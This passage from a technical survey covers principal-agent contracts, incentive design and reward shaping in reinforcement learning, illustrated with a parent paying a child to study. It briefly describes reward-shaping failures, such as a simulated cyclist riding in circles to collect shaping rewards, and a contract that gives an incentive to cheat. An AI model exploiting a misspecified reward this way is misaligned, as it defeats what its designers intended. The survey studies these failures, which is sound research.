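So far, the principal could always see what the agent did. Suppose the child has started coming straight home, but the parents work until six and can't see whether it studies for the weekly test. They see only the test result, which depends partly on luck. If they want the child to study, they have to offer a contract, which is a promise of payments that depend on observed outcomes.

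### The price of hidden effort

Studying costs the child 1 in effort and gives it a 0.7 chance of passing. Not studying costs nothing and gives it a 0.2 chance. The parents promise b for a pass and f for a fail. As before they cannot fine the child, so neither amount can be negative. The child studies if

0.7b + 0.3f − 1 ≥ 0.2b + 0.8f

which simplifies to b ≥ f + 2. The cheapest contract pays 2 for a pass and nothing for a fail, plus a little extra to break the tie. A child who studies then collects 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 on average for effort that costs 1.

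Economists call the remaining 0.4 the agent's rent. The parents can't avoid it, because a child who doesn't study may still pass by luck and so collects 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average for no effort. Studying has to be worth at least as much. The payment therefore also rewards the behaviour the parents want to prevent, as the treats at home did when the child could visit the park first and still collect part of them.

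The rent changes which actions are worth paying for. Studying raises the chance of a pass by 0.5, so if the parents could see the child study and pay it 1 for doing so, they would do this whenever a pass was worth at least 2 to them. With hidden effort they pay 1.4, so a pass has to be worth at least 2.8. If it is worth 2.5, studying would add 1.25 to the family's joint value at a cost of 1, but the parents do better to offer nothing. A principal who can see the agent's actions and has no spending limit should choose the policy with the highest joint value, but that rule fails here because the principal also wants to keep the rent low.

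Suppose effort costs c and raises the chance of success from p to q. The bonus for success must be at least c/(q − p), and at that minimum the rent is pc/(q − p). If a child could never pass without studying, there would be no rent. If the child passed six times in ten without studying, the bonus would have to be 10 and the rent would be 6.

Fines would remove the rent. The parents could pay 1.6 for a pass and take 0.4 for a fail. A child who studied would then receive 1 on average, which just covers its effort, and a child who didn't would receive nothing on average. This works only if the child can pay the fine and doesn't mind risk, since a child who studies and fails ends up 1.4 worse off than one who never accepted the contract.

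Better information also reduces the rent. Suppose the school awards distinctions, which go to 30 per cent of children who study and 2 per cent of those who don't, while the overall chances of passing stay the same. A bonus paid only for a distinction has to be 1/0.28, or about 3.57, but the expected payment falls to 1.07. The rent is now 0.07 instead of 0.4, because few children get a distinction without studying.

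With more actions and outcomes, the principal can solve a linear program for each action to find the lowest expected payment that makes the agent choose it. The principal then compares the actions by their value minus this payment.

### Hidden actions in a sequence

Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put a problem of this kind into every state of an MDP. David Parkes, who helped to found policy teaching, is one of the authors. Each step of their model runs as follows:

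1. The principal sees the state s and offers a contract b, with a non-negative payment b(o) for every possible outcome o.
2. The agent sees the state and the contract and chooses an action a.
3. Chance produces an outcome o, with probabilities that depend on s and a.
4. The agent receives r(s, a) + b(o), and the principal receives its own reward for the outcome minus b(o).
5. The process moves to a next state that depends on s and o.

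The principal never sees the action. The next state gives no information about it beyond what the outcome gives, because the action affects the next state only through the outcome. If every outcome could come from only one action, the model would reduce to payments for observed behaviour. The principal has no budget limit and treats payments as a cost, so it does not face the knapsack problem.

The two parties' plans depend on each other, so Ivanov and colleagues define a solution as a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Each party's plan must be its best response to the other's from every state onwards, including states they never expect to reach.

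This rules out some useful threats. Suppose there are two tests, a pass is worth 3 to the parents, and nobody discounts the future. With a bonus of 2, the parents get 0.7 × (3 − 2) = 0.7 from each test, or 1.4 in total. Without a bonus, they get 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 from each.

Now they announce that a child who fails the first test will get no offer for the second. Passing the first test therefore also gives the child access to the second bonus, which is worth a rent of 0.4. The parents can cut the first bonus to 1.6, and their total rises to 1.65:

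- The first test brings them 0.7 × (3 − 1.6) = 0.98.
- The second brings 0.7 after a pass and 0.6 after a fail, or 0.67 on average.

However, once the child has failed, the parents would gain by breaking their word, because 0.7 is more than 0.6. A child who realizes this won't believe the threat, and 1.6 will then be too little to make the child study. Only parents who can commit in advance get the 1.65. Economists call that solution a Stackelberg equilibrium. In an example from Ivanov and colleagues, a similar threat raises the principal's value from 1 to at least 1.04.

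They have practical reasons for giving up this advantage. A child who studies still fails three times in ten, and the parents would then have to carry out a threat that hurts both sides. Agents that are still learning make more mistakes and try bad actions on purpose, so they would trigger such threats often.

The threat works only because the child earns a rent, meaning a payment above the cost of its effort, that the parents can withhold. If the parents could see the child study, they would pay exactly the cost of its effort, leaving no rent to withhold. Ivanov and colleagues prove that the two kinds of equilibrium coincide when actions are visible.

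### Solving for the contracts in turns

Their method for finding the equilibrium alternates between solving the agent's problem and the principal's. It starts from any set of contracts, such as paying nothing. It then finds the agent's best response to every contract the principal might offer now, assuming later contracts stay as they are. Given those responses, it finds the principal's best contracts, which replace the previous set. It repeats both steps until the contracts stop changing.

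Suppose a child who fails the first test must leave the course, so the second test comes only after a pass. In the first round, the child expects no later bonus, and the parents set both bonuses at 2. The second bonus is right, but the first is too high. In the second round, the child knows that a pass leads to a rent of 0.4, so the first bonus falls to 1.6. A third round would change neither bonus. The parents don't need to make any threat this time, because the school's rule ends the offers after a failure.

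After one round, the last step is always correct. After two rounds, the last two are, and so on. If the steps are numbered from 0 to T, the method reaches the equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. Ivanov and colleagues also state that every round brings the principal's Q function closer to its final value, which would make stopping early useful. Their proof of this is less convincing, because it treats the principal's optimization as linear even though it involves taking a maximum.

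With an infinite horizon, the method can cycle without converging. In one example, the agent can make an effort to move between two states, and the principal earns 1.5 for each move. At first the agent expects no payments, and the principal calculates that offering 1.25 is enough to get the agent to leave state 1. But an agent that expects the same offer whenever it is in state 1 has a reason to stay there, and now requires about 1.65 to leave. The move is worth only 1.5 to the principal, so it withdraws the offer. The agent goes back to expecting nothing, and the principal offers 1.25 again. This can't happen when actions are visible, and a single round starting from zero payments is then enough for any horizon.

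Each of the principal's steps uses a linear program like the one for a single test. Write Q̄(s, a) for what the agent expects from taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards, leaving out the payment for the current outcome. To induce a target action a*, the principal chooses non-negative payments that minimize

Σ P(o | s, a*) b(o)

subject to, for every other action a,

Σ P(o | s, a*) b(o) + Q̄(s, a*) ≥ Σ P(o | s, a) b(o) + Q̄(s, a)

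where both sums run over the outcomes. For the first test in the course, Q̄ is −1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = −0.72 for studying and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for not studying. The bonus has to make up a difference of 0.8 by way of a 0.5 difference in the chance of passing, which again gives 1.6. The principal works out what it would earn from each action at this lowest price, including its own future value, and induces the best one.

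### Replacing the exact solution with neural networks

For larger problems, Ivanov and colleagues train two neural networks by Q-learning on simulated experience. One estimates Q̄ for the agent, and the other estimates the principal's value of inducing each action. The principal has access to the agent's network during training because the linear program needs Q̄. The researchers then test the contracts on agents whose values the principal cannot inspect.

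Adding a margin, which Ivanov and colleagues call nudging, again protects the principal from small errors. If the parents may have misjudged the value of each action to the child by up to 0.1, they need a margin of 0.2, which raises the bonus from 2 to 2.4 and the expected payment by 0.28. If the parents could see the child's effort, the same margin would cost only 0.2. The margin costs more the harder it is to tell the actions apart by their outcomes.

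The first experiments simulated a ten-stage project as a tree of 1,023 states. In each state the agent chose between a free action and a costly one, and the outcome matched its choice 90 per cent of the time. In equilibrium, the principal paid for the costly action in about 60 per cent of states. Ivanov and colleagues generated three such trees with random costs and rewards and trained the networks five times on each. When the agent responded perfectly, the learned contracts gave the principal about 98 per cent of the best possible value without any nudging. They induced the right action in only about 90 per cent of states, so most of the mistakes were probably in states that the agent seldom reached or where the choice made little difference.

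The second set of experiments used the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player collect coins on a seven-by-seven grid for 50 steps. A coin of a player's own colour is worth 1 to that player, and any other coin is worth 0.2. Both would do better if each left the other's coins alone, but selfish players take whatever they can reach. The principal wants to maximize the players' total reward while paying as little as possible.

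As in k-implementation, the payments should make cooperation worthwhile whatever the other player does. In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Promising each player 1 if both cooperate would make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection would remain one too. Also promising 2 to a lone cooperator makes cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player does. If both cooperate, the principal doesn't have to pay the extra 2.

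In the Coin Game, exact payments of this kind would have to depend on each player's whole policy. Ivanov and colleagues approximated them by assuming that the other player either always follows the principal's recommendations or always ignores them. They then trained new players from scratch with the learned payments. These players earned nearly as much total reward as fully cooperative players, and the payments amounted to a little over 30 per cent of that total. The players followed the recommendations in roughly 80 to 90 per cent of states. Spending the same amount on topping up rewards at a fixed rate achieved much less.

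The method at first did no better than the fixed rate on a three-by-three grid, which should have been easier. The new players found policies that earned them 5 to 10 per cent more than the recommended ones. An extra payment of 10 per cent of the total reward solved the problem, but the principal would not have known to add it without the second phase of testing.

The Coin Game experiments do not test hidden actions, because the principal sees every move. The evidence on hidden actions comes from the three trees, where the researchers knew the probability of each outcome and could calculate the right answer exactly.

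Ivanov and colleagues motivate their work with language models that call on tools and on other AI agents, often run by different companies. Their experiments use much simpler agents. Each is a small network trained on the sum of its reward and its payments, so payments affect what it learns. If another company's language model did the work, the payment would go to that company. The contract would give the company an incentive, but the company would still have to get the model to act accordingly through training or instructions.

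### Learning what the actions do

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, study almost the same model, with the next state as the outcome. For example, a platform shares revenue with video creators but cannot tell them what to produce. The principal sees the action after paying but can't make the payment depend on that action, as when a platform can recognize careless work but can't define it in a contract.

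If the principal knows the costs and probabilities, it can work backwards from the last step and find the contracts in polynomial time. The result is better understood as the subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the best contracts for a principal that will choose again in every state. Wu and colleagues present it as the optimum for a principal that commits to all its contracts before the agent acts. But in the example of the two tests, working backwards gives the parents 1.4, while committing to make no second offer after a fail gives them 1.65.

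They then ask how much a principal loses while it learns. Their agent is "far-sighted", meaning that it plans ahead within an episode. It doesn't try to influence offers in later episodes, so in the terms of policy teaching it is myopic. Wu and colleagues justify this with platforms that have so many users that no single one affects what the platform learns. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret over T episodes grows as follows:

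| What pay can depend on | Agent's costs | Steps per episode | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the action | unknown | one | √T |
| the outcome | unknown | one | T^(2/3) |
| the outcome | known | one | √T |
| the outcome | known | several | √T |

After a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

Learning about hidden actions leads to large losses because the cheapest contract for a good action depends on the bad ones. The parents can't set the bonus for studying without knowing how often the child would pass without studying. The simplest way to find out is to let the child not study for a while. In the second case in the table, the principal spends about T^(2/3) rounds inducing each action in turn, which gives estimates with errors of about T^(−1/3). It then uses the contract that looks best. Over T rounds, errors of that size add up to another loss of about T^(2/3). Before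 it starts, the principal also has to know at least one contract for each action that induces it.

A principal that knows the agent's costs can learn more easily. It varies the payments around the point where the agent switches from one action to another, and infers how the actions differ in their chances of producing each outcome. It needs to know the costs because the switching point gives only the ratio of the extra cost to the increase in the chance of success. The child starts to study at a bonus of 2 whether effort costs 1 and raises the chance of a pass by 0.5, or costs 0.5 and raises it by 0.25. Observing an agent in different environments raised the same difficulty.

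The multi-step result of Wu and colleagues makes the strong assumption that the principal knows the agent's costs, though not what its actions do. Zhang and Parkes instead assume that the principal knows how actions change the world but not what the agent wants. If the principal knows neither, only the slower guarantee applies. The principal can extend this guarantee to several steps by treating every possible policy as a single action, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the method soon needs too much data and computation.

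All the results for hidden actions also require each action to make some set of outcomes more likely than any other action does, by at least λ. For studying, that set is a pass, and λ is 0.5. A margin of ε to protect the principal from its own errors can cost as much as ε/λ, so these margins become expensive when λ is small.

Wu and colleagues offer two ways to compute the contracts when the task has several steps. One optimizes the whole plan at once, which keeps the regret low but takes too much computation. The other works backwards from the last step and is fast, but its regret bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. They leave open whether any method avoids both problems.

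Learning is much harder if agents differ in ways the principal can't see. According to Wu and colleagues, earlier work by Zhu and others shows that regret can then grow almost in proportion to T when there are many possible outcomes, so the principal may learn little of use in a realistic time.

### When the agent knows more about the state

An insurer can see which treatment a doctor gives, but not how ill the patient is. Hao Zhang and Zenios (2008), in *A Dynamic Principal-Agent Model with Hidden Information*, study this kind of problem in an MDP with a fixed number of periods. In each period, the agent privately observes the state and takes an action the principal can see, and the principal pays the agent. The principal commits to the contract for all periods, and the agent may quit if staying would leave it worse off.

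The contracts of Ivanov and colleagues depend only on the current state, which the principal can see. When the state is hidden, the principal can pay for actions instead. Zhang and Zenios note that no contract does better than this for a single period. Over several periods, the principal may do better by asking the agent to report the state. The contract then sets the action and the payment based on all the reports so far, and is designed so that the agent does best by telling the truth. Zhang and Zenios prove that the principal loses nothing by considering only such contracts. As before, the agent can choose from a menu instead of reporting, for example when an insurer lets doctors pick a payment plan.

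One of their examples has two periods, two states and two actions. The plan with the highest joint value uses action 1 throughout. If the principal insists on this plan, an agent that starts in state 2 gets a rent of 1.2, because it could otherwise gain by claiming to be in state 1. The optimal contract makes that claim less attractive by giving an agent that reports state 1 a less efficient second period, which lowers the rent in state 2 to 0.8. When the agent is in state 1, the inefficiency reduces the joint value from 5.5 to 4.5, but this happens only 15 per cent of the time. On average, the principal's value rises from 6.01 to 6.2. If state 1 had a probability above about 0.29, the principal would do better to keep the efficient plan and pay the higher rent.

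The agent takes the same action in the first period whatever it reports, so a contract based only on past actions could not treat the two states differently in the second period. The principal gains because it can use the history of reports and commit to the contract. It gives up value in one future to save on rent in another, as the parents did when they threatened to end their offers after a fail. Without commitment, the principal would want to return to the efficient action after hearing the report.

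Memory makes the contracts harder to compute because the principal doesn't know which state the agent is in, so it has to keep track of how much it has promised the agent in each possible state. The method works backwards over these lists of promises, and the best contract sometimes chooses the agent's action by lottery. Zhang and Zenios expect the method to be practical only for small numbers of states and actions. A principal can sometimes avoid this difficulty by replacing a long contract with a series of short ones. Zhang and Zenios cite a 1990 paper by Fudenberg, Holmström and Milgrom that gives conditions under which this is possible when actions are hidden.

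In the example, the agent knows its first state before it decides whether to stay, so the principal has to leave it some rent for that knowledge. *Dynamic contracting* (Eső and Szentes, 2017) shows that, in a general model where the agent's private information changes over time and its payoff is linear in money, the principal has to pay only for what the agent knew before it signed, not for what it learns later.

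If an agent will learn something only after it signs, the principal can set the initial terms to offset what the agent expects to gain from that information. For example, if neither the parents nor the child know how hard next term will be, the parents can start with a lower payment in return for a flexible deal later. But a child who already knows they hate mathematics can hold out for more. The lower initial payment may also have to be negative, so a principal that can't charge the agent may not be able to use this method.

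### What the contract leaves out

All these models assume that the principal knows every action the agent might take. Suppose the parents have forgotten that the child can cheat, which costs it 0.3 and gives it a 0.9 chance of passing. With the bonus of 2, cheating is worth 1.5 to the child, while studying and not trying are each worth 0.4. Any bonus above about 0.43 makes cheating better than not trying, so the parents' offer gives the child a reason to cheat that it didn't have before.

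No contract based on the result alone can get the child to study. Cheating takes less effort than studying and leads to a pass more often, so rewarding a pass always favours cheating, while rewarding a fail favours not trying. The parents have to observe something else or make cheating harder, for example by asking the school to supervise the test.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that designers of rewards for AI systems face this problem all the time. The reward a designer writes down differs from what people value, just as a contract differs from what the parties want. The ideal would be what *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) describes as a complete contingent contract, which would specify what to do in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think contracts between people are usually incomplete, and perhaps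 have to be.

People manage with incomplete contracts because they interpret them using outside sources, such as laws and social norms. A babysitter whose instructions don't mention fire still knows to take the child out of a burning house. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI systems that could fill gaps in the same way, by reproducing the mental processes that connect a contract to the rules and expectations around it. Their proposal doesn't include an algorithm like those for hidden actions.

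The parents can solve the problem of hidden effort with a large enough bonus, and the rent is what this costs them. But if they have left out an action or measured the wrong thing, a larger bonus gives the child a stronger reason to do what they didn't intend. The comparison between contracts and AI design is imperfect, because an employer adds pay to preferences the worker already has, whereas the designer of an AI system may write the entire reward. Such a designer doesn't have to pay rent or compensate the system for its effort, but can't count on the system to use common sense about what the reward was for.

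## When the agent, the principal or both are still learning

Most of the agents discussed so far already knew what each action would bring them. A child who has just moved to the neighbourhood has to find out by trying the park, the library and the way home. Extra rewards can help such a learner sooner reach the policy it would have settled on anyway, or they can make it settle on a different one. Policy teaching usually needs to change the final policy. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves its policy by trial and error, researchers have mostly wanted to speed up learning and have tried hard to avoid changing the final policy.

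### Rewards that speed up learning and change nothing else

Adding rewards during training to guide a learner is called reward shaping, and it can easily change the task by accident. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a simulated bicycle that has to move right, one place at a time, to reach a goal that gives a reward of 100. Each move loses 1. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move right, the bicycle gains 2 by moving right and loses 1 by moving left, so it gains 1 each time it goes right and back again. Without discounting, it does better to do this forever than to finish. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into the same problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point.

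Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, avoid this by charging the learner for leaving a state as much as they credit it for arriving. They give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following reward to a move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. To see that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, add up the discounted extra rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

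[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided the potentials are bounded so that discounting makes the last term vanish. From a given start state, every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. The Q value of every action in s falls by Φ(s), so the differences between actions don't change either. If the agent's reward violated the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) constraints for a target policy before the shaping, it still violates them afterwards.

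Suppose the parents give Home a potential of 10 and the other states 0. The child earns 0.5 × 10 = 5 for going home from School, but then loses 10 − 5 = 5 for every step it spends there. Discounted back to School, these losses total 5 and cancel the gain, so the child still prefers the park. With suitable negative potentials, the parents could make all these amounts non-negative, but they would then spend the same total whatever the child did, without changing its behavior. The simplest case is paying the same amount in every state.

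Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other change to the rewards for moving between states, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make the learner adopt a suboptimal policy in some MDP. A principal who wants a new policy has to choose from these other changes.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that every move around a loop can earn a positive shaping reward. The learner still gains nothing by looping because every other path earns the same discounted total. This corrects a common explanation of why the method works, which is that a loop earns no shaping reward.

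The guarantee can also fail when a task ends after a fixed number of steps. By the formula in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), a learner that stops after T steps keeps an extra reward of γᵀΦ(s_T), which depends on its final state. If the child's afternoon lasted three moves and Home had a potential of 10, the child would keep 1.25 for finishing at home, so its best plan would be to stay at the park until the last move and then go home. Designers can prevent this by giving every final state a potential of zero.

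Some extensions of the method have lost the guarantee. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 technique for converting any added reward into a potential that also depends on the action and the time. In 2022, Behboudian and others showed that this conversion can change the optimal policy. They proposed reducing the added rewards to zero by the end of training.

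Shaping helps most when the potential is close to V*, the value of each state under the best plan, as in Lieder and colleagues' pseudo-rewards. Designers rarely know V* in advance, so they estimate it. In a grid where a move succeeded 80 per cent of the time, Ng and colleagues set the potential to the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. The learner improved faster with this potential, and also with a potential half that size.

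Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit also depends on the learner's initial Q values and on the task's own rewards. They improve shaping by adding a constant c to the potential, which changes the reward of every step by −(1 − γ)c. This doesn't change which policy is best, but it affects whether an action the learner has just tried looks better or worse than those it hasn't tried, and therefore what it tries next.

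### Finding the price of each choice

If every afternoon brings the same single choice and nothing carries over to the next day, the MDP reduces to a multi-armed bandit, a problem of repeated choice named after slot machines. Let sₐ be the child's reward for option a, and θₐ the option's average worth to the parents. To get the child to choose a, the parents have to pay the difference between sₐ and its favourite option's reward, plus a little to break the tie. For example:

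| Option | Child's reward | Payment needed | Worth to the parents | Left after payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Park | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Library | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Home | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The parents would most like the child to be at home, but they keep more after payment when the child goes to the library, because it has the highest joint value. If they know neither the child's rewards nor how much each option is worth to them on average, they have to learn both. Their regret over T afternoons is the most they could have kept, 0.3T, minus what they can expect to keep while learning.

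Dogan and colleagues studied this problem in *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (2023). Their principal observes the agent's choices and its own noisy reward. It usually acts on its current estimates but sometimes experiments at random. In *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (2024), Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues criticize the resulting bound because it grows exponentially with the number of options.

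Scheid and colleagues separate the two things the principal has to learn. The principal first finds the price of each option by binary search, using about log₂T offers per option. With T = 1,000 afternoons, ten offers for each place are enough to find its price to within 0.001. The principal then adds 1/T to each price to prevent ties. The final price is at most 2/T too high, so the parents overpay by at most 2 in total after the search.

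The principal then subtracts each price from the reward it receives and gives the result to an ordinary bandit algorithm. UCB, for example, adds an allowance for uncertainty to each option's estimated value and chooses the option with the highest total, so it keeps trying options with little data. With K options, regret grows at most roughly as √(KT log T), or as log T if one option is clearly the best.

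These rates nearly match the best possible for someone who chooses the options directly. Having to persuade the agent therefore adds little to the loss from learning, though the principal still has to pay the agent. However, the constants are large. In the example, the bound for 1,000 afternoons is about 1,600, which is more than the parents could lose by doing badly every afternoon. For 100,000 afternoons it is about 4,500, or 0.045 per afternoon.

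Scheid and colleagues extend the method to a setting where the options change each round and their value to the principal and to the agent depends linearly on d features. Regret grows as d√T log T. They describe this as the first algorithm for learning incentives in this setting.

In both versions, the agent is myopic and knows its own rewards, which never change.

### When the agent is learning too

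A child who has never been to the library can't respond to incentives to go as reliably as one who has. *When the Agent Learns Too* (2023), by Dogan and colleagues, considers an agent that solves its own bandit problem. At the start, neither the principal nor the agent knows the average reward that any option gives either of them.

The incentive needed to make an agent choose an option changes as the agent learns. Suppose the child judges each place by its average experience there. After one good visit to the library, worth 1, and one bad visit, worth 0, the average is 0.5. Another bad visit lowers it to 0.33, so the parents have to offer 0.17 more the next day. If they had already used binary search to find the smallest incentive that worked, that incentive would now be too low.

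The payments also affect what the agent learns. A child who had a bad first day at the library might never go back on its own, even if it would enjoy most later visits. If its parents pay for a few more visits, the child may eventually go without payment. The change is permanent because the visits corrected the child's beliefs. If the child already knew its preferences, the parents would have to keep paying.

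*Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2024) studies two kinds of learner. A self-interested learner always chooses the option whose average past reward plus current payment is highest. An exploratory learner sometimes chooses something else, for reasons the principal can't predict. The principal knows only that the probability of such a choice in round t is at most c₀√(log(2t)/t). If c₀ is 1, the limit is about 23 per cent in round 100 and 3 per cent in round 10,000.

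Liu and Ratliff prove regret bounds that grow, up to logarithmic factors, as √T for the self-interested learner and as T^(2/3) for the exploratory one. Exploration makes it harder to learn from a single response, because an agent that refuses an offer just to explore can mislead a binary search, as a planning mistake can. The principal has to repeat an offer often enough to tell the agent's preference from its exploration, and it loses money on poor offers meanwhile.

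### Steering a group of learners

When agents learn whole policies, the principal can treat their learning as an MDP of its own. The agents' current policies are the state, and the payments are the principal's actions. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, use this idea for what they call Markovian agents. Such agents update their policies according to a rule

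πₜ₊₁ ~ f(· | πₜ, r + uₜ)

where πₜ is the agents' joint policy at step t, r is their own reward and uₜ is the payment. The update may be random, but it depends only on the current policy and the current rewards. Huang and colleagues motivate this with evidence that people give too much weight to recent experience.

Their main example is the Stag Hunt, in which two players each decide whether to hunt or gather. Each gets 5 if both hunt and 2 if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the gatherer gets 4. It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to hunt, and also for both to gather, but learners often end up in the second, which is worse for both. If the other player hunts with probability q, a player's expected payoff is 5q from hunting and 2 + 2q from gathering, so hunting is better only if q is above 2/3.

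Suppose each player starts by hunting with probability q = 1/2. A payment of a little over 0.5 for hunting makes it the better choice, so both players start to hunt more often. The payment needed is 2 − 3q, which falls as q rises and reaches zero at q = 2/3. After that, they learn to hunt without help. A temporary payment is enough because the outcome the principal wants is already stable. A target that is not an equilibrium would need continuing payments. But the main objective of Huang and colleagues scores only the policy at the end of the steering period, so a strategy can do well even if its effect disappears once the payments stop.

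If the principal knows the learning rule, it can often steer the agents to whatever policy it wants. Huang and colleagues prove this for natural policy gradient, a rule that makes an action more likely when its advantage is positive. The agents must start with a nonzero probability of taking every action, and the principal needs enough time and a high enough cap on payments. The proof chooses payments that make each action's advantage proportional to log(π*/πₜ), where π* is the target policy and πₜ is the agents' current policy. The advantage is then positive for actions the agents take too rarely and negative for those they take too often.

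A principal who doesn't know the rule has a finite list of possible rules that includes the true one. It can simulate each rule as often as it likes but can steer the real agents only once. It looks for a strategy that maximizes the average, over the rules on the list, of

β × (value of the final policy) − (total payments)

where β sets how much the result matters compared with the cost. The strategy can depend on everything the agents have done so far, so it can try a payment, see how quickly they respond and adjust.

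The best such strategy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other strategy lowers the cost or improves the result under one rule without making something else worse. If some strategy can bring the agents close to the goal under every rule, the chosen strategy will too when β is large enough.

In one Stag Hunt experiment, the agents' average learning rate was either 0.7 or 1.0, and the principal didn't know which. Huang and colleagues compared a strategy that updated its beliefs about the rate with strategies designed for one of the two. These are the results from 25 starting points:

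| Strategy | Slow learners: success | Slow learners: cost | Fast learners: success | Fast learners: cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designed for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Designed for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Updates its beliefs | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

If both kinds of learner are equally likely, the adaptive strategy costs about 12 per cent less than the strategy for slow learners, but it fails in about 7 per cent of cases, compared with fewer than 1 per cent for the other. A principal who cares mainly about reliability would do better to assume that the agents are slow learners.

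Updating beliefs over a long list of possible rules takes too much computation. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest using payments in the first steps to reveal the true rule, and then steering as if the best guess were correct. They tested this with ten agents who all had to cooperate. Some agents learned more slowly when payments were high, which could earn them more money. Each agent had one of three thresholds for slowing down, so there were 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible groups.

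With well-chosen payments, the principal identified the group almost perfectly within 30 steps, compared with more than 300 for random payments. Its final result was close to that of a principal who knew the group from the start. But in the experiment, the principal could observe a sample of every agent's learning rate at each step, which would be hard to do with people.

In another experiment, the principal needed less information and saw only the recent movements of two agents on a grid. The agents had neural-network policies and could chase a stag together or go after hares. Without payments they settled for hares, but with payments they learned to chase the stag.

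### When a slightly smaller payment loses everything

A government sets a tax rate, waits for people to adapt and then considers another change, because it can't adjust the tax after every decision a household makes. This is a bilevel problem like the one Chen and colleagues studied in environment design. A perfect planner's behaviour jumps in response to a payment, just as it does in response to a change in the environment.

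Suppose the child chooses at School where to spend the whole afternoon. The park is worth 2 to the child, and home is worth 1 plus a treat with a total discounted value of x. The parents value the park at −1 and home at 2 − x. When x is below 1, the child chooses the park and the parents get −1, so they learn nothing from a small change in the treat. When x is above 1, the child chooses home, and each small reduction in the treat increases the parents' payoff until one reduction sends the child back to the park.

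Now suppose that the child sometimes makes mistakes, as Chen and colleagues assume, and goes home with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(x − 1)/λ))

where a larger λ means more mistakes. With λ = 0.1, the parents can tell at x = 0.5 that a slightly larger treat would help, because their result improves at a rate of about 0.16 per unit of extra treat. Their best offer is about 1.28, which brings the child home 94 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.01, the best offer is about 1.05, but at x = 0.5 the slope is practically zero again.

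The parents therefore have to choose between a model with a useful slope and one that describes a careful child accurately. An offer of 1.28 is right if the child is as erratic as the first model assumes, but it wastes almost 0.28 each afternoon if the child plans perfectly.

*Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. The agent then has exactly one best policy, which changes smoothly with the rewards. The principal chooses one set of rewards or transitions for many agents, whose preferences or circumstances vary at random, to maximize the average result. This extends Dufton and Larson's problem of making one offer to several agents.

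The principal only has to watch the agents' paths through the states. It doesn't need to know how they learn, as long as they come close to their best policies after each change. To estimate the slope, the principal works out how a small change in its offer would affect the value of each action. If it changes only payments, the effect depends on how often the agent later reaches the states or actions that earn them. Parents can count how often their child is at home without knowing how much the child likes the park, though they need to know λ. If the principal changes the transitions instead, it also needs to estimate how much the agent values the states it might reach.

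Each estimate is noisy, but the method still converges to a stationary point, where no small change would help. The bound on the squared slope shrinks as 1/√T after T changes, so halving the bound on the slope itself takes 16 times as many changes. The agents also have to relearn after every change. If the principal controls their training, it can stop most runs early at random and correct for this in its estimates. To get the bias in the slope estimate below a level proportional to 2^(−K/2), ordinary Q-learning needs a number of steps proportional to K2ᴷ, while the early-stopping method needs only about K² on average. For K = 10, ignoring constants, that is 100 steps instead of 10,240.

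Thoma and colleagues tested the method on a grid with four rooms, where the agent had one of two goals. The principal wanted the agent to pass through a certain square on its way to the goal, and could impose small penalties, which the original version of policy teaching doesn't allow. For one of the goals, the principal had to block the shortest path.

In the configuration that Thoma and colleagues chose to illustrate their method, it scored 0.91, compared with 0.58 for Chen and colleagues' method and 0.59 for one that only compared results at nearby settings. The other two methods got stuck with penalties too small to divert the agent. Thoma and colleagues think the noise in their own estimates helped their method escape. But across all nine configurations, their method clearly beat Chen and colleagues' method in two, tied with it in two and did slightly worse in five. Chen and colleagues'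 method had one advantage in the comparison, because it had complete access to the agent's MDP and could calculate the slope exactly.

They also simulated a tax authority and two groups of households with different tastes. Their method raised social welfare by about 25 per cent and set a low tax on the good that households liked most on average. The method that compared nearby settings reached about the same welfare, but more slowly.

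### Learning from old records

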